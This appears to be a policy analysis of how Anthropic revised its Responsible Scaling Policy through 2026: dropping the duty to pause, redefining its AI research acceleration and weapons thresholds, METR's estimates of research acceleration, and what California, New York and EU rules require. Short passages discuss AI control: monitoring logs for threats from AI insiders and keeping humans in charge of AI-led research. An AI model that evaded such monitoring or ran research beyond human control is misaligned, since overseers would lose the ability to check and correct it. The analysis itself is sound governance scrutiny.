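Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from the stronger impression when they dismissed critics, recruited people who cared about safety, and promoted voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though a smaller one than the earlier belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He disputed the point about regulation because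 he saw voluntary commitments as a way to show that similar laws could work.

Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the claims that people had relied on the commitment, but was surprised at how few had said exactly who promised what and which decisions they had based on it. These missing details matter more for judging how much harm the revision did than for judging whether Anthropic misled people, because a company can create a false impression even if nobody can prove they changed jobs because of it. GovAI's analysis, which broadly accepted the reasons for the change, also concluded that Anthropic had made the commitment seem binding and failed to correct that impression.

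Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to revise requirements in response to new information. By 2026, the company had found its tests less conclusive than it had hoped, governments had done less, and security that could withstand state attackers looked further away. These findings concerned the drawbacks and usefulness of pausing, but none showed that a model at the higher thresholds would be safe without the safeguards, and Anthropic still recommended similar protections to the industry. The change therefore went beyond correcting a mistaken estimate of danger, which was the clearest ground for revision in the 2023 text.

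The loss of trust also has practical consequences. Voluntary commitments motivate companies partly because breaking them is embarrassing, as Karnofsky himself had argued. Mowshowitz observed that public anger was how these commitments were enforced, so Anthropic could hardly treat that anger as a further reason to stop making them. He now reads the company's promises as statements of intent. If others do the same, Anthropic will find it harder to reassure competitors or governments with a promise, a particular disadvantage because it blames its problem on a lack of coordination.

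### Gains and losses

Researchers at GovAI disliked version 3.0 at first but became more favourable after studying it. They thought a company that could not meet its own safeguard requirements had three choices. It could pause and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the duty to pause and invoke the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the duty, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third choice because they thought Anthropic probably would not have paused in practice.

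The revision's main benefit was transparency. Risk Reports give Anthropic's reasons for continuing and cover some models that it uses only internally, where a dangerous system may operate before the public hears of it. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that did this in a structured way. Anthropic had also not reduced its existing protections, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguards that a competitor introduced at comparable cost.

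But they also thought losing the duty to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Admitting high risk in a report that defends a release will attract less attention than breaking a promise to stop. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to the RSP, and some might weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic still writes its own reports and judges its own progress in most cases.

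Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Engadget, welcomed the reports and the Roadmap but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. The old policy set thresholds at which someone had to ask whether to stop. If danger rises gradually from one report to the next, each decision to continue may look reasonable compared with the last.

GovAI's three choices leave out some intermediate ones. GovAI itself suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of sufficiently capable models. Anthropic could also have kept the duty to pause for cases where the missing safeguards were ones it knew how to build. It still has an incentive to exaggerate the danger from competitors, since it can use that argument to justify proceeding. Version 3.0 addresses this by involving the board and the trustees, but Anthropic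 could have required the same approval for using the old exception.

### Being free to pause and being bound to

Anthropic clarified its position on voluntary pauses on 2 April, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It wrote that its commitments did not prevent it from holding back a model in situations it had not listed, and that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer.

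The sentence is useful as a statement of intent, but it adds almost no obligation. A company can stop whether or not its policy says it may, and it keeps a promise to consider stopping even if its executives consider it and decide to continue.

Under the old duty, when safeguards were inadequate, anyone who wanted to continue had to find an interim measure, prove that the safeguards were good enough or persuade the board to change the policy. Under version 3.1, outside the listed situations, the person who wants to stop has to make the case for stopping despite pressure from customers, investors and competitors. The old duty could also influence decisions long before a pause, because a security team could tell the rest of the company that training would stop unless the security work was ready.

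Because Anthropic could revise the policy, the old duty to pause was weaker than a law, but it still constrained the company more than the freedom to pause that replaced it. To escape the duty, Anthropic had to get the board's approval and publish a new text that people could criticise. Under the new policy, it can decide not to pause without publishing a revision, and outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed pausing.

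In November 2026 the company used that freedom. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

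*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to punish every pause. They might react very differently to the multi-year pause that Karnofsky feared. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week pause with a rising share price probably does not meet that test, though a much longer delay after January might.

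## Redefining the AI research threshold before it was met: 2026

When Anthropic removed the general duty to pause in February 2026, it kept a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research. The threshold still determines which models count as "highly capable", and the few remaining duties to delay apply only to those models. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and July. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold.

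The July wording can only be harder to meet than the April wording, and Anthropic adopted it while its own estimates were close to the threshold. The change could have delayed the finding that the threshold had been met by about four months at most, and may not have delayed it. The February rewrite had much more effect than the July change on what Anthropic had to do once it met the threshold.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

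Since version 2.0, Anthropic has looked for two signs: AI that can replace researchers, and AI that speeds up progress as a whole.

| Version | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An entry-level researcher | "Dramatic acceleration", about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
| 2.1, March 2025 | An entry-level, remote-only researcher (AI R&D-4) | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" (AI R&D-5) |
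| 3.0, February 2026 | No separate threshold for an entry-level researcher | Dramatic acceleration |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Fully substitute" for all research scientists and engineers | Double the pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same as 3.1 | Double that pace, and also double the fastest extended pace observed without such help |

By April 2026, Anthropic had greatly raised the bar for replacing researchers and was asking whether its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five. A model that could replace every junior researcher but none of the senior ones would not meet this test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that even in November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to meeting it. In practice, the threshold in 2026 has been about speed.

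Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example that appears in both version 3.1 and version 3.4. If developers ordinarily triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, and because growth compounds, this gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, not 18-fold. In general, if baseline growth is *g*-fold a year, the threshold is *g*²-fold.

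The 2024 wording also squared baseline growth, but fixed it at 35-fold, which gave a threshold of roughly 1,000-fold. If baseline growth were now 9-fold, reaching 1,000-fold would mean fitting more than three ordinary years of progress into one, since 9³ is 729, so the newer test would be easier to meet. The comparison is rough because Anthropic offers the 9-fold figure as an illustration, not a measurement.

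Anthropic adds that doubling progress is "not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. The best guess in Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was that making researchers' labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship held for slightly larger gains, doubling progress would take labour about 5.6 times as fast. The essay described even the fourfold gain as very unlikely at the time.

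One reason for the gap is that some of the work does not speed up. If half of the work is not coding and stays as slow as before, even instant coding can only double the output, as a commenter noted in a discussion of a model by Kwa, a METR researcher who studied Anthropic's coding output.

### The second baseline

In April Anthropic compared the pace of progress with one baseline, the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In July it added the fastest extended pace it had observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. Let R be the pace Anthropic observes or expects, N the pace it would expect now without AI's help, and H the fastest extended pace from the past. The tests are then:

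**Version 3.1: R ≥ 2N**

**Version 3.4: R ≥ 2N and R ≥ 2H**

The next table shows when the second condition matters. In every example, the fastest past growth was 9-fold a year. Half that pace is 3-fold a year, because two years of 3-fold growth equal one year of 9-fold growth.

| Invented example | Growth without AI's help | Actual growth | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 9-fold | 81-fold | Met | Met |
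| AI doubles a pace that would have halved | 3-fold | 9-fold | Met | Not met |
| AI quadruples a pace that would have halved | 3-fold | 81-fold | Met | Met |

In the second example, progress would have halved without AI, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but AI's contribution keeps the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic gave this kind of case as its reason for the July revision. It argued that if a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling AI's contribution, the trend may continue instead of accelerating.

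Anthropic also replaced the April condition that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" with a July condition that this seem likely. Both changes loosen the policy, because a situation that doesn't meet the April threshold can't meet the July one.

The reasoning is sound if the purpose is to detect a runaway process. Anthropic wrote that it intended the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. It conceded that this had been difficult to turn into a test.

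But in the second example, a shortage conceals that AI already accounts for half of the year's progress. If the shortage ended, growth would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold without any improvement in what AI contributes. Because an expected doubling counts, Anthropic could declare the threshold met in advance if it foresaw the recovery. Otherwise, the warning would come after the acceleration had begun.

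### The weapons threshold

In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic redefined another threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons. This change is harder to classify. Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team build weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model crosses it if it can substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team that includes people with recent PhDs could complete the whole process, from design to release, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

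Replacing a specialist from start to finish is more demanding than giving significant help, so this requirement loosens the policy. But the weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, which tightens it. Anthropic also compares the model with a world with only the best AI of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as people get used to stronger systems.

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the new definition better tracks the threat, but it cited no test results there. The immediate stakes were low, because a model that crossed the threshold would still have required little beyond ASL-3 protections.

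### How close Anthropic was in July

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. One of its smaller changes allowed a Risk Report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, used all 30 days and covered models up to 15 July. The report describes both redefined thresholds in its introduction.

In the report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. Models scored too well on the company's best task-based tests for the results to reveal much, so Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of the pace of progress. In the public version, it wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

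Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold.

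METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it was right. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it wrongly implied that the estimate was clearly below the threshold.

METR had criticised the previous report more severely. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to show this. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, which is how Anthropic met the threshold six months later.

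These reports still gave outsiders more to criticise. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its weapons classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had at first been sceptical of the reporting practice and had been wrong.

The dates still look bad for Anthropic. It raised the threshold on 8 July and reported on its position as of 15 July, when one of its own indicators stood at 1.97. Whether it would have met the threshold under the old wording depends on what was driving progress, which METR was able to examine more closely that autumn.

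### METR's estimate of the pace

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it free use of their models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI.

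METR had better terms for the November assessment than for an earlier engagement. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from the internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not do so or make any redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered.

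METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

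- Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and stressed that this was very uncertain.

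These figures cannot be applied directly to the policy's test, because METR compared the current pace with the past, while the test also depends on what the pace would be today without AI's help. Suppose progress is 2.0 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Other factors alone would have brought it to 1.2, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2.0 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7, which is short of a doubling. If progress were three times as fast as before, the same calculation would give 3.0 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1, and Anthropic would meet the test.

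METR's staff did not all draw the same conclusion. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", based on her reading of METR's report and the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and was surprised mainly that so many people found the estimate surprising. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised the 2025 security revision, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration is much clearer once the data include models Anthropic uses internally.

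Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is real, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help others do so. But much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's candour. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted evidence.

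### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic disclosed the finding in successive drafts of its share prospectus, a document in which misleading statements can create legal liability. In the original draft of 26 October, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In the first amendment, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred. It added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it and was still assessing the data.

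METR published its two reports three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The finding did not rest on observations of current models. Zinner noticed that the line about not having designated any current model had disappeared, and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

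The day before that filing, Anthropic had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which was about the direction of the company's research as a whole rather than a single model.

The current definition has the strength of letting Anthropic act on expectations. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond too late. Anthropic followed the more cautious reading of its policy by declaring the threshold met before any single model clearly crossed it. However, readers cannot evaluate the forecast, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models, and the prospectus doesn't name the models, the expected speed or the date.

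### Whether an earlier wording would have applied sooner

The entry-level researcher threshold would almost certainly have applied first. Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which was already struggling in February to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. The company has since built more capable models, so it would have been very hard to keep ruling this out through the summer.

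The 2024 standard for dramatic acceleration is harder to apply. If the 9-fold baseline is roughly right, the pace would have to more than triple to reach 1,000-fold growth, which is beyond the top of METR's range. But Anthropic would again have had to show that it was far enough below the threshold. That would have been difficult, because one reasonable analysis of the data gave 2.9 and there was little agreement about how to convert benchmark scores into effective compute.

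Apart from the stronger verb, the April and July tests may have been equivalent. The second baseline matters only if H is greater than N, meaning that progress without AI would now be slower than it was in its best extended period. METR's central figures suggest the reverse, because factors other than AI had apparently sped progress up a little.

Under the July wording, Anthropic had to make a new judgement about which period to use as its baseline, and the result could depend heavily on that choice. In August, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025. If it treated that period as the fastest extended pace without AI's help, progress would have to double again from that higher level to meet the threshold.

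The word "expect" probably mattered more. It appears in both versions, so Anthropic could have relied on it in August, when an indicator stood at 1.97 and a private report described a factor above two as plausible. Anthropic had some reason to wait, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. But if it had applied its November reasoning in August, it might have reached its finding three months earlier without revising the policy.

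The July revision therefore looks poorly timed, but there is little evidence that it helped Anthropic. A company determined to avoid the threshold would probably not have declared it met four months later, based on a forecast, just before selling shares to the public. By then, though, the threshold no longer carried a general duty to stop.

### What meeting the threshold required

Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, and Holden Karnofsky had expected that reaching that level would take a long pause or something close to one. If that version had still been in force and Anthropic could not show that its models were far enough below the threshold, the company would have had to either pause or revise the policy under much closer scrutiny.

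Version 3.4 instead commits Anthropic to a programme of security research, monitoring, alignment assessments and jailbreak testing. For the monitoring, the company has to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for threats from insiders, including other AI systems.

Anthropic had started on these tasks well before November. In October, it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it checked by comparing it with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. This is useful preparation, but none of these plans requires Anthropic to delay further training until the security research succeeds.

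The required outside review of significantly redacted Risk Reports and the duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic must delay if it is clearly in the lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all competitors at this level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

The November finding leaves unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. Under Version 3.4, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, but the company based its finding on future models and a general trend. Anthropic could argue that no existing model qualifies, and the next Risk Report would then not need an outside review on this ground. The duty to delay is broader because it also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and a forecast that future models will double the pace of progress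 seems to describe such a model. But Anthropic would still need clear evidence about its rivals before that duty applied.

In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more, but it did not announce a halt to anything. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November and the delay to the next model's pretraining came nearly three weeks after the filing. Both were voluntary unless Anthropic privately concluded that one of the duties to delay applied.

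The company is also considering a revision in the other direction, to preserve human control, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). In the 2 November amendment, it wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely on its own, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically feasible.

The update would tighten the policy if it required human approval for some research decisions. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, but the policy doesn't limit how much of the research AI may direct. If Anthropic used a model internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, the policy would specifically require only that Anthropic cover that model in a Risk Report.

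Such a rule could hurt Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz concluded from the original prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Requiring people to understand and approve each important step would slow that loop. It would also constrain Anthropic soon after taking effect, since the company already expects AI to double the pace of its progress.

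## What must be disclosed and whether a revision can be unlawful

Anthropic has to publish every revision of the RSP, but no statute in California or New York forbids the company from loosening it. California requires the company to follow a published safety framework, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet that requirement, so a revision of the RSP usually doesn't change what the state can enforce. European rules come closer to limiting how Anthropic can revise the policy.

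### What Anthropic's own rule reveals

Anthropic must publish each new version by its effective date and log the differences, but its rule doesn't require it to explain them. The company has usually given some reasons, but the amount of detail has little to do with the size of the change. In May 2025 it wrote a paragraph of argument about one footnote. The changelog entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 is two sentences long, and the second refers readers to an explanation elsewhere.

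Readers had to compare the documents themselves to learn what Anthropic had removed in version 3.0. On its page of past versions, Anthropic linked redlines for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the requirements it deleted. GovAI compared the texts and found that the new policy no longer covered radiological or nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, and that Anthropic had not explained why.

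Anthropic's descriptions of its own changes can also differ from one page to another. In April 2026, it wrote on its website that neither of the two updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy. It made a similar claim in the changelog but added that the new wording of the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes", a qualification missing from the website.

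The rule gives outsiders no advance notice, and Anthropic doesn't have to say whether it was meeting the old standard when it made the change. Version 3.4 leaves the handling of suspected breaches mostly to the company. Anthropic must investigate reports from staff, document its findings and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. Each Risk Report must also cover notable departures from the safety practices described in the previous report, so a shortfall could be disclosed months later.

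Directors' votes and trustees' advice can also stay private. But employees who disagree with a revision have some freedom to say so, because Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from publicly raising safety concerns.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and how the company will update the framework.

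If a company makes a material modification to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and no official has to approve the change. A company could apparently comply by writing that its old tests were too strict or that a competitor had released a similar model. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final law doesn't either.

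SB 53 therefore allows a company to loosen its framework, within limits. The new framework must still address all ten topics, so the company could weaken its chapter on security but not delete it. The company must also comply with whatever text it has adopted. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked mainly embarrassment, but now it also risks a civil penalty if the policy is its framework under SB 53.

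That penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so one maximum penalty would cost it less than a day's revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, which SB 53 neither requires nor rules out. The penalty section provides only for money and doesn't mention orders to stop training or withdraw a model. For a large company, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

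SB 53 also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers statements outside the framework too, so it can apply to what Anthropic writes in the RSP, its changelog or a Risk Report. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The ban and the duty to justify changes are stronger together than alone. Suppose a company drops a security requirement from its framework because it cannot meet it, but writes that new research has shown the requirement is unnecessary. The revision is lawful, but the justification may violate the ban on misleading statements. Giving the true reason would not. SB 53 therefore puts some pressure on companies to admit when they are loosening a rule for convenience, although a vague justification would be hard to prove false.

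Proof would probably have to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report the company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company, with monthly updates on any investigation.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said it was confident it had complied.

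### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework rather than use the RSP as its framework under SB 53. It said the new framework would be used for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply.

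If Anthropic revises the RSP but not the compliance framework, California can enforce the same duties as before, even if the revision loosens the RSP. The exception would be any part of the compliance framework that depends on the RSP's current wording.

The February 2026 rewrite came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Because the duty to pause was in Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its SB 53 compliance framework, Anthropic could delete it without giving the justification that the law requires for changes to a framework. This made little difference, since Anthropic published its reasons the same day. The duty's placement would have mattered much more if Anthropic had kept the duty and then ignored it, because the Attorney General could have sued if it had been in the compliance framework.

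The compliance framework is broader than the RSP in at least one way, since it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which Anthropic removed from the RSP in version 3.0. SB 53 includes these dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic has less freedom to drop them from the framework, which the state enforces.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true of material changes to the compliance framework, which Anthropic must publish and justify, but not of changes to the RSP, which only Anthropic's own publication rule prevents it from making quietly. SB 53 does not stop Anthropic from openly abandoning a commitment, even one in the compliance framework.

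There is a good argument for having two documents. A voluntary policy can be more ambitious and candid because failing to follow it is not in itself an offence. If Anthropic could be fined for breaking any promise in the RSP, its lawyers would have a strong reason to make the promises vague, and the company would have less reason to admit small failures. When it disclosed in 2024 that it had finished some evaluations three days late, it risked only criticism. Under SB 53, a similar disclosure about its compliance framework could amount to admitting a violation.

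But this arrangement also lets Anthropic decide which of its promises the state can enforce, because the law sets the topics the compliance framework must cover and leaves the content to the company. Anthropic can put modest commitments in the framework and keep the demanding ones in a policy that its board can change without legal consequences.

The Attorney General could argue that the RSP is also a framework under SB 53, since it fits a literal reading of the law's definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified that document. Anthropic also states in version 3.4 of the RSP that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not as any statute defines it. Anthropic's reading seems the better one, because the RSP does not try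 to cover all ten required topics. A court might be less willing to accept Anthropic's label if it found that the company actually made its safety decisions under the RSP and kept the other document for show.

### Revising before and after a breach

When SB 53 covers a document, the order of events can determine whether a company has broken the law. Suppose a framework requires an outside security audit before each release, and the company deletes that requirement because it wants to release a model without an audit.

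| Order of events | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Company deletes the requirement, publishes the new text and its reasons, then releases the model | No violation |
| Company deletes the requirement, releases the model, then publishes the new text and its reasons 20 days later | Publication is on time, but it is unclear which text applied to the release |
| Company releases the model, then deletes the requirement | The release violated the framework, and the revision does not undo this |

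The uncertainty in the middle row comes from the 30-day period. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with its published framework, so the old text applied until the new one was published. The company could reply that the 30 days would make little sense unless a modification could take effect before publication. Anthropic's publication rule for the RSP is stricter, because a new version cannot take effect before it is public.

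In the last row, the company has already failed to comply with its own framework. SB 53 penalises this, and nothing in the law lets a later revision cure it. It is harder to prove that the failure came before the revision. If a company narrowed a security standard in its legal framework shortly before a release, as Anthropic did with the RSP in May 2025, investigators would need internal records showing what its security was like before the change and when the old requirement had begun to apply.

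The law therefore favours companies that revise early. A developer that expects to miss a requirement can lawfully loosen its framework a week before the requirement applies, but one that tries to comply, narrowly fails and revises a week after that date has committed a violation, even though its safeguards may be better than the first developer's.

This result is awkward, but it would be difficult to avoid without a rule that freezes a framework for some time before a release. One advantage is that a company must publish an early revision within 30 days, so outsiders can see the change and judge the reasons for it, whereas the company may be able to hide an ordinary breach.

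### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, so the Act did not apply to any of Anthropic's eight revisions up to version 3.4.

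The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, repeats California's rule almost word for word. A company must publish any material modification to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and the rule does not prohibit modifications that loosen the framework. New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", which could make a vague framework easier to challenge. Only the state can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

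New York may eventually demand more than California because it is creating an office to carry out its law. The office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. It might use this power to ask for earlier notice of changes. A ban on revisions that loosen a framework would be harder to justify, because the extra requirements the law describes all concern information.

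### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice named an Anthropic model as an example of these models. Following the Code is one way to comply with the Act, and Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to keep a safety framework and explain in a changelog how and why it made each update. Within five business days of confirming an update, the company must give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. It must also assess the framework at least once a year and record in that assessment any failure to follow it, with the reasons. Neither SB 53 nor the RSP's publication rule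 directly requires a company to disclose whether it was meeting its old standard. But the Chapter's rule on notifying the AI Office mentions only the framework and its updates, so officials may have to ask for the assessment.

The Code also restricts what a framework can contain, and some of these restrictions resemble requirements that Anthropic removed from the RSP:

- **Preparing for the next level.** In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance. For the main risks it names, the Code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, and a general description of the safeguards for every tier.
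- **Insiders.** In May 2025, Anthropic excluded employees with access to systems that process model weights from its security standard. The Code requires a company to specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, in light of what its models can do. A company could perhaps still exclude some insiders, but it would have to defend the choice to the AI Office.
- **Stopping.** In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general duty to pause. Under the Code, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for error.

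The last requirement is the closest thing in these laws and codes to the RSP's old duty to pause. It is less strict than it sounds because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the company has to justify those criteria, and any updated framework must be at least "state-of-the-art". If a company loosened its criteria just so that a model would meet them, it might be unable to show that they still kept the risk acceptable. Proceeding despite unacceptable risk because competitors were doing the same would also be hard to reconcile with the Code.

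The Code may also restrict the timing of changes. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The wording is unclear on whether this deadline applies to updates or only to the first framework. If it does apply to updates, a change made eight days before a release, as in May 2025, would come too late.

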